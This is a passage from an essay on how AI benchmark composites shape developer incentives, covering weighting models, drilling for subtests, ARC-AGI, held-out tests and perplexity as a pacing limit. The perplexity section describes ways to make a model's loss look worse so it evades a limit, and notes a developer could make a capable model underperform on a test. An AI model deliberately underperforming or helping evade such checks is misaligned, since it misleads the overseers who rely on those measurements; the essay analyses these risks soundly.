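The subtest scores are Aa plus noise, and the composite adds them up using the weights v. The laboratory wants a high composite, but effort costs money and an unpredictable result is worth less to it than a certain one. It therefore chooses its effort to maximise:

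vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The three terms are the expected composite, the cost of the effort and a penalty for risk. (The raised T means that the entries are lined up for multiplying and adding.) The penalty doesn't depend on effort, so the laboratory keeps working on each activity until the next unit would cost as much as it adds to the composite. Its best effort is:

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

In words, the laboratory does more of an activity if it raises heavily weighted subtests, and less if its cost climbs steeply. This effort produces expected subtest scores of Aa*, or Mv, where:

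M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ

M is the improvability matrix. Each diagonal entry shows how much a subtest score rises when the publisher adds one unit to that subtest's weight. Each off-diagonal entry shows how much one subtest score rises when the publisher adds weight to another subtest, and it is large if the same activity improves both.

The publisher can now predict how the laboratory will respond to any set of weights. It wants the value of the resulting scores to exceed the cost and risk by as much as possible:

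wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The best weights are:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With only one subtest, this reduces to improvability × value / (improvability + risk aversion × noise). Suppose two unrelated subtests each have a value of w = 1, and risk aversion × noise is 1 for both. If their improvabilities are 4 and 1, their best weights are 0.8 and 0.5. Noisy subtests get less weight because a risk-averse laboratory needs a bigger reward to work on them. If there is no noise, or the laboratory doesn't mind risk, each subtest's weight equals its value.

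The formula gives more weight to subtests that are easy to improve, which seems backwards if they are easy because developers can train for them specifically. This happens because every extra point in the model has value in itself, however the laboratory obtained it. That assumption is reasonable if customers want exactly what the subtest measures, but not if the subtest matters only as a sign of general ability. To study divide-and-conquer optimisation, we have to separate gains in general ability from gains specific to the subtest.

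### General work and drilling

Suppose a composite score is the plain average of *m* subtests, with no noise, and each point on it is worth 1 unit of effort to a developer. The developer can do two kinds of work. General improvement raises every subtest by 1 point per unit, including subtests outside the composite, and *a* units of it take 2*a*² in effort. Drilling raises one subtest by 1 point per unit, and *a* units of it take *a*²/2 in effort.

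One unit of general improvement raises the composite by 1 point. After *a* units, further improvement takes effort worth 4*a* points per unit to the developer. The developer therefore stops at *a* = 0.25, where the effort per unit equals the gain, and the composite has risen by 0.25 points.

One unit of drilling on one subtest raises the composite by only 1/m. The cost of the next unit is *a*, so the developer stops at *a* = 1/m, which adds 1/m × 1/m to the composite. Doing the same for all m subtests adds 1/m, so the total gain is:

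gain in composite = 0.25 + 1/m

| Number of subtests | Gain in composite | Share from drilling | Gain on a held-out subtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 29% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 4% | 0.25 |

The developer does the same amount of general work in every row, and only the amount of drilling changes. A reader who took the composite at face value would expect a held-out subtest to improve by 0.75 when there are two subtests, three times the true gain of 0.25, and by 0.30 when there are twenty, which is close to the true gain.

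Any published score, including a composite, gives people a reason to game it. The incentive is strongest with a single benchmark, because combining several subtests reduces the reward for drilling each one.

Suppose that only general improvement is useful and that the publisher could set the stakes, meaning how much a composite point is worth to the developer. Higher stakes would lead to more general work but also more drilling, which costs money and achieves nothing. With m subtests, the best stakes are m/(m + 4) of what they would be if drilling were impossible, which is one third for two subtests and five sixths for twenty. In practice, customers and investors largely set the stakes, and they may care most about a score when it is least reliable.

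### When a broader battery helps

The table assumes that drilling for one subtest does nothing for the others. If one method of training raises several subtests at once, adding more of the same kind gives little protection. Call the subtests that one method can raise together a family, and suppose that drilling a whole family costs no more than drilling one subtest. The gain from drilling is then:

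gain from drilling = sum over families of (family's share of the weight)²

| Twenty equally weighted subtests | Share from drilling |
|---|---|
| Each needs its own drilling | 17% |
| Five families of four | 44% |
| Two families of ten | 67% |
| One method raises all twenty | 80% |

Twenty subtests in two families are no better than two subtests, so the number of families is what matters. Applying the same formula to the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index gives a share of 33% if each needs its own drilling, the same as for eight equally weighted subtests. But five of the nine, which make up 60% of the Index, mostly test how well a model carries out work on a computer (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests). If one method raised all five, the share would be 62%. We invented the costs in this calculation, so these percentages show only how much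 the grouping matters and are not estimates for any real model.

The experiments described earlier found families of subtests of different sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models multiple-choice practice, which closed the gaps between them on three benchmarks. Goldstein and colleagues tried different kinds of practice, and each helped mainly on whichever of five instruction-following tests it most resembled. A publisher therefore can't identify families from the subtests' names, and has to train a model on one subtest and see which others improve.

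The protection also weakens when drilling takes less effort. If drilling took a tenth of the effort, twenty subtests would give the same 67% share as two did before. Software that generates practice questions is likely to have this effect.

Set-up work has the opposite effect, since it can remove the incentive to drill any subtest in a broad battery. Drilling one subtest brings the developer a net benefit of 1/(2m²), which is 0.125 with two subtests but only 0.00125 with twenty. If studying each subtest and collecting material reduced that benefit by 0.005, a developer would still drill both subtests in the short battery but none in the long one.

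However, a broader battery doesn't always make a training method more general. Wang and colleagues expanded the set of tasks from 12 to 22, then gave their agent optimisers a second budget. GEPA recovered, as described earlier, but only by writing more lessons for individual tasks. Meta Harness fell from 68.2% to 59.1%, though that is only four fewer successes in 44 attempts. RELAI-VCL, with its rule against breaking what already worked, rose from 72.7% to 77.3%. How a developer chooses improvements may therefore matter as much as the number of tasks.

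Chollet claims that adding tasks does not produce a different kind of evaluation, and he is right in that developers can still prepare for every task on the list. But in the model, adding tasks can greatly reduce the amount of drilling, provided the new tasks need separate preparation.

### What the audit found

Haupt and colleagues also tried to measure improvability in real models. They tested a suite of small models with 4 billion parameters on OLMES, a standard set of multiple-choice questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. The models differed in how much pretraining (learning to predict text), supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) or reinforcement learning they had received.

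The table shows how often each kind of training was the cheapest way to raise the probability of a right answer. For each question, the cost is the estimated dollar cost of enough training to raise that probability from 0 to 1, if it kept rising at the measured rate.

| Cheapest kind of training | Share of questions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
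| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

They conclude that a plain average would steer laboratories towards questions where fine-tuning can raise scores and away from those that need pretraining. This is plausible because fine-tuning is cheap. But each kind of training affects thousands of questions at once, and a laboratory cares about the combined effect. If pretraining slightly improved results on nearly every question, it could be the best way to raise the average even if it were the cheapest option for only a few questions.

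The results also don't show that the laboratory would be drilling. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, yet fine-tuning was estimated to be the easiest way to improve performance on a question about performing tricks with trained dogs. The models may have become better at answering questions in general, or the estimate may be mostly noise. When the researchers repeated the calculation with resampled data, the dog question ranked anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd for ease of improvement, out of nearly 15,000.

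To measure chance variation, they compared eight versions of a smaller model that differed only in the random choices made during pretraining. Results on HellaSwag questions varied about three times as much as results on MMLU questions of similar difficulty. A likely reason is that HellaSwag's wrong answers are designed to look plausible to weak models, so a small change in the model can change which answer it picks. Under the formula, a cautious laboratory would put less effort into questions with such variable results unless they brought a larger reward.

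They estimated each question's value using a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over or help with. By this standard, every mathematics question in their sample was worse than at least one general-knowledge question. They stress that workers' preferences are only one measure of value, which leaves out groups such as consumers and scientific users.

The audit doesn't calculate the best weights, which would require the full matrices and a measure of the laboratory's risk aversion. Its models are also far smaller than leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues don't know which way that biases the results. The formula is useful for thinking about incentives, but nobody can yet put reliable numbers into it for a current model.

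### Competing for first place

Developers often care more about beating their rivals than about their score. Haupt and colleagues extend the analysis to two identical laboratories that compete for a prize, where only the winner's model gets used. The formula for the weights has the same form, but a number that can be negative replaces the laboratory's risk aversion.

That happens when the prize is so large that both laboratories spend too much on winning. The publisher should then favour noisier subtests, because more luck makes extra spending less worthwhile. This odd recommendation depends on the laboratories being identical and one of the two models going to waste. But it shows how a race for first place can reverse advice that makes sense for a single developer.

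Gordienko and colleagues compare training on test data to bribing voters in an election, with the datasets as the voters and the models as the candidates. They prove that no efficient algorithm can always find the cheapest set of datasets to train on. That proof gives publishers little protection, because the researchers could calculate the cheapest set exactly for the real benchmarks they studied. A developer could also settle for a more expensive set that fits its budget.

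*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a contest in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities. It finds that the leading models have become closer in performance, but that some developers have kept distinct strengths and weaknesses. These differences are evidence that a single score doesn't lead every developer to build the same model. Developers could still be drilling subtests, because those with different data and expertise would find different subtests easiest to improve.

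### The case for a single number

A reader choosing between two models, each with dozens of results, needs a way to combine those results. Without a published composite, people each combine them in their own way, often without saying how. A published composite at least has weights that others can inspect and criticise.

Composites also stay useful longer than single benchmarks. Understanding AI reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is hard to score much above 93% honestly, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A publisher can replace a saturated benchmark in a composite and keep the same scale, as long as enough models have taken both the old tests and the new ones.

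A lasting scale can reveal changes that no single benchmark would show. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the speed-up began in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so more drilling on the index's benchmarks could in principle explain it. But growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete also sped up by 40% in October 2024. That makes drilling for the index a less likely explanation, though developers also knew about METR's measure.

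Epoch AI also combines the index with data on computing power to estimate how much progress comes from more computation and how much from better software. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the index to argue that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons would be very hard to make with a separate list of results for each model.

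The strongest argument for publishing a single score may be that it leaves developers less room to choose flattering results. Suppose a model of exactly average general ability takes the ten subtests in the first worked example, and its developer publishes only the best three. Those three will be about 0.76 standard deviations above average because of specific skills and luck. In the same example, training hard for four subtests raised the average of all ten by only 0.4. Leaving out bad results therefore raises the published average more than drilling does, and it requires no extra work.

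A composite prevents this only if the same list applies to everyone and the developer can't withhold results. Haupt and colleagues point out that laboratories also choose which benchmarks to submit their models to, so publishers compete for submissions while laboratories look for favourable weights. The paper leaves this problem unsolved. Publishing the subtest scores alongside the total would keep most of the benefits of a single number and let readers see which subtests rose.

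### Perplexity as a yardstick

A publisher could also avoid the problem of adding up subtests by measuring one very broad skill. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He proposes comparing developers by how well their models predict text and using the results to inform shared safety standards.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. To test it, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

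loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, so perplexity reflects many abilities without anyone choosing weights for them, although whoever selects the text makes a similar choice. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training models to predict text.

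The essay included figures for 13 OpenAI models, tested on unseen material from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. This means perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

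Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the general idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

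Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he publishes Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

The first is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using a composite capability score:

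| Model | Pretraining loss | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 comes from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model by this score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were released almost three years apart.

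Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A developer under a limit wants a bad score, so this is Goodhart's law in reverse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that can never produce the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but developers could use subtler ones, such as changing how the model splits text into tokens.

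A less extreme trick would be to mix the model's predictions half and half with random noise. That would roughly halve the probability of each correct token and add about 0.69 to the loss, which equals more than four years of progress at the recent rate if OpenAI's figures use the same units. The developer could switch the noise off after the test.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift, because a laboratory that can't gain from one activity will put more effort into another.

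How much a limit on perplexity would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among reasoning models of any perplexity, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over directly, since companies under a limit would put far more into the methods it still allowed.

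Both this estimate and Kaplan's comparison use a composite to show what perplexity misses. Reinforcement learning made models more useful, but it is also a convenient way to train them for benchmarks whose answers a computer can check. Some of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 may therefore come from gains in specific skills, and the composite scores alone can't show how many.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they think other ways of slowing progress would be better. They reply that missing some advances makes a limit incomplete but not harmful, and that laboratories could improve the standard as people found ways around it. They worry more that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit was lifted or broken. Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies that use different tokens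 and data. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one company's models would still be informative, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Alongside loss, Kaplan recommends tracking how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Measuring overall capability would probably require a composite score again, but a limit on it would change developers' incentives. A developer close to the limit would have a reason to stop training on subtests, since that brings the score closer to the limit without making the model more capable in general. The developer would also have a reason to make a capable model do badly on the test.

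## Checks that separate a general gain from a trained one

Subtest scores show which parts of a composite rose, but not why. To find out, researchers can test a system on unfamiliar tasks, rewrite the old questions, give rival systems the same training, or study the pattern of successes and failures behind the total score. Each check detects only some trained gains.

### Contests with unseen games

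The most direct check is a held-out subtest, a kind of task that neither the model nor its developers could prepare for. Detterman's higher level was based on the same idea. If a new model gains ten points on the composite but none on the held-out subtest, training on the composite's subtests probably produced most of the gain.

AI contests such as the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, have applied this principle. Entrants submitted programs without seeing the games that would decide the result. The programs could simulate the effects of their moves in advance, so general search methods worked on many games. But the first winning entry succeeded in only about half of its matches.

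The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 used tests adapted from experiments on animals, such as finding food behind a barrier. Entrants could train their programs in the same simulated arena but not on the tests themselves, which the organisers kept secret. The winning program passed fewer than half of them. Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, found that children aged 6 to 10 did about as well as the programs at simple navigation, but better when they had to take a detour or remember that hidden food still existed.

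Both contests hid the tasks but revealed the kind of environment they would take place in, so developers could prepare for that environment in general. The best-known held-out test in AI has had the same problem.

### How developers prepared for ARC

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and rely only on what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls core knowledge, meaning ideas about objects and basic geometry that people have at birth or acquire very early. Language and schooling should therefore give no advantage. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the original corpus has 1,000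 puzzles, 200 of them private.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark and a yearly contest. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and that a 2024 entry reached 53.5% by training further during the test.

The foundation released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles require several steps of reasoning and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. That year's winner scored 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next winner scored 91.25%.

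The private puzzles protect against memorised answers, but they have the same format as the public ones. A developer can therefore practise the format at length:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of ARC.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

Once a model has practised on millions of such puzzles, most private ones will resemble something it has seen. ARC Prize (2025) believes that leading models have benefited from training on ARC-like data, "either incidentally or intentionally", but doesn't know how much. Its main evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store colours as numbers, and in its reasoning the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently seen ARC material,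 much of which has been public since 2019. Its knowledge of the colour code doesn't show that it had practised on synthetic puzzles or that practice had raised its score.

Very small networks are better evidence that developers can train for ARC specifically. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, solved 45% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified as of December 2025, scored 37.6%. The last two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is loose. But Claude can also write software and discuss history, which the small network presumably can't.

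The larger models' gains probably came from both practice and better reasoning, and the old format couldn't separate the two. ARC Prize credits reasoning models with real progress because they can adapt to puzzles further from their training data than earlier models could. In March 2026, language models that answer without a reasoning stage still did badly on even the first version, although they too could learn from the public puzzles.

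### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a typical person who completed the level on a first attempt:

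level score = (person's actions / system's actions)²

If the person took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person, and later levels count for more. Trying everything at random therefore earns very little, even when it eventually works.

To counter preparation, the designers published only 25 games and kept 110 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. They also made the private games harder and deliberately different in kind from the public ones. To check that two games were distinct, they asked whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. If the games are distinct, a program that just switches between separate solutions would need nearly as much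 new code for each game as for the first.

The foundation also refuses to publish official scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts self-reported results, lists an agent called Tycho that also scored 100% on these games.

Researchers hired by the foundation tested how well specialised harnesses transfer. They built harnesses while looking at only three of the games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But the game with the 97.1% score was not one of those three, so the harness did transfer to at least one new game. The results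 support only the weaker conclusion that transfer was very uneven.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while a provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

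| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The OpenAI and Google models got their best scores with a provider adapter. OpenAI had already complained about the standard conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. Those settings aren't specific to ARC, so the improvement was not a trained gain. A low score on a held-out test can come from the test conditions, so it doesn't prove that a model's other scores are due to training.

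The new games also revealed large differences between models that did about equally well on the old puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

One explanation is that developers had trained some of these models on ARC-style puzzles until their scores reflected little else. Another is that the games also require memory and exploration, which the puzzles don't. The large effect of the adapter supports the second explanation. ARC Prize's list omits which harness each model used. The table is good evidence that scoring high on the puzzles doesn't guarantee scoring high on the games, but we can't tell from it how much training contributed.

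The later gains probably include something general. The private games differ from the published ones, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Astra's notes show it working out the rules of each game and inventing a compact notation for them, which a stored list of solutions would not produce.

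However, ARC-AGI-3 was a better held-out test in March than in November. Developers had seen previews since July 2025 and could have trained models on thousands of similar games, which a computer can score. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A high score in November therefore shows that a model can handle new games of this kind, but is weaker evidence that it can handle kinds of task its developers had never considered.

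Contestants prepare their systems specifically for the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source model. The system plays a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules, and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes this to many separate design and training choices, so the score also measures how well a person prepared the system.

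ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A held-out test has to keep changing once developers know about it. If its designers always choose tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, each new version will tend to make machines look worse than a neutral sample of tasks would.

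### Rewriting a familiar subtest

An easier check is to keep the type of task but use new questions of equal difficulty. This can reveal memorised answers, but not hard training on that type of question.

Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) applied this check to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often people solve them. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the original questions tended to drop more, which is what partial memorisation would produce.

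Harder mathematics has shown larger drops. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) changed details such as constants and variable names in problems from a university contest. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the altered ones. All the other models they tested also did worse, though for some the drop was small enough to be chance.

New contests provide unseen questions, so no one has to rewrite old ones. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American contest, but the best models also did well on newer and harder competitions. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not explain the models' mathematical ability.

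A drop in scores on new questions is difficult to interpret if those questions are harder than the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recreated the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of tuning had produced real progress.

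Comparing drops between models is therefore more informative than looking at the size of one drop. If every model loses about ten points, the new questions are probably harder. If one model loses twenty and equally strong models lose none, its old score was probably inflated. Testing people on both versions, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues did with a sample of their problems, also helps show whether the difficulty changed.

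### Training every model before the test

A third check gives every model the same practice before the test, which covers what rewritten questions miss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used it to compare older and newer models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used it in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* to test whether different benchmarks would then rank the same models highest.

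Researchers took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests. For each benchmark, they trained a fresh copy of every model on the same set of up to 50,000 practice questions, then tested it on separate questions. This produced 1,464 trained models.

To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models two benchmarks put in the same order:

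tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, this means that they agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before and 88% after.

| Measure | Without equal training | With equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
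| Average tau between NQ-Open, a trivia benchmark, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Correlations increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance therefore also grew, from 70% to 86%. If all 24 benchmarks correlated equally, those shares would correspond to correlations of about .69 and .85.

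Correlations between benchmarks became stronger with equal practice, which is evidence that the scores reflect something general. If the correlations had arisen because some developers spend more on preparing for every benchmark, equal practice should have weakened them by reducing differences in preparation. Uneven preparation had therefore mostly made a common factor harder to detect.

Other evidence suggests that practice didn't create the factor. Zhang and colleagues compared models' perplexity before the extra training with their benchmark rankings after it. The average tau was 0.78 for models that had only learned to predict text. It was 0.51 for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, probably because that tuning makes models better at benchmarks but worse at predicting ordinary text.

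The common factor may largely reflect size and training. It rises with pretraining compute, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks might agree less for models closer in size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks with anomalies during training, including some on which many models failed to improve, so the rest suit the method unusually well.

A score taken after equal training measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which is how well it does after adaptation to a task. That is useful to a company choosing a model to train further, but someone who will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary score. Neither score shows how the model would do on a task that has no practice material.

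The result can depend on the practice material too. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on the same mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their method needs only one question with a known answer, and the choice of question changed the result by less than 1 point.

Few outsiders can apply either method to the leading models, because companies don't usually let them retrain those models freely. Many newer benchmarks also lack practice questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that publishers supply them. This would make equal training possible, but it would also make it easier for developers to train in advance.

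### Looking behind the total

Readers can also look at the separate results instead of the total. The stricter averages discussed earlier lower an uneven system's total, but they don't show where it is weak.

Artificial Analysis published an example in autumn 2026. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

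| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. At these rates, Astra would also give about 24 wrong answers and Carbon about 4. A lawyer checking references might care more about that gap than about any difference in their total scores. Yet AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of the Intelligence Index, and its score combines how many questions a model answers correctly with how often it declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. A model can therefore make up for frequent guessing by answering more questions correctly or by writing better code.

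This kind of profile can show that a gain is limited to one subtest, but not what that subtest required. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding this out, called ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is.

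The method has four steps:

1. Write a scale for each demand, with descriptions of each level from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high).
2. Have a language model rate every question on all the scales.
3. Record which questions a system answers correctly, and find the level of each demand at which it succeeds about half the time. These levels form its ability profile.
4. Train a separate statistical model to predict from the ratings whether the system will succeed on a new question.

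A question about which of two obscure treaties expired first might rate 1 for reasoning and 4 for historical knowledge. A system that succeeds half the time on questions rated 3 for historical knowledge would probably fail it, however well it reasons. A single score for "question answering" would not show why it failed.

Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and used them to profile 15 language models. Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, reported that predictions of whether a model would answer correctly were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the statistical model's training. However, the 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model succeeds, because always predicting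 success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right.

The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. One based on civil service examinations was supposed to test logical reasoning but also required specialised knowledge. TimeQA, which tests reasoning about time, had few easy or very hard questions, so it couldn't show the full range of a system's ability.

ADeLe could help identify trained gains, although that was not its main purpose. A researcher could build a model's profile from other benchmarks and use it to predict the score on a suspect one. If the model scored 90% where its profile predicted 60%, and did no better than predicted on other benchmarks, training for the suspect benchmark would be a likely explanation. A demand missing from ADeLe's 18 scales could produce the same discrepancy. If a developer had trained for all the benchmarks used to build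 the profile, the whole profile would rise and the discrepancy would disappear.

### Measuring generality separately

Some readers will want a short summary of a profile that can have many dimensions. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed two numbers instead of one. Capability measures how much a system can do, and generality measures how consistently it can do everything up to a given difficulty.

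To calculate them, a researcher puts tasks in order of difficulty and plots the success rate at each level. Then:

capability = area under the success curve

spread² = 2 × area under (difficulty × success rate) − capability²

generality = 1 / spread

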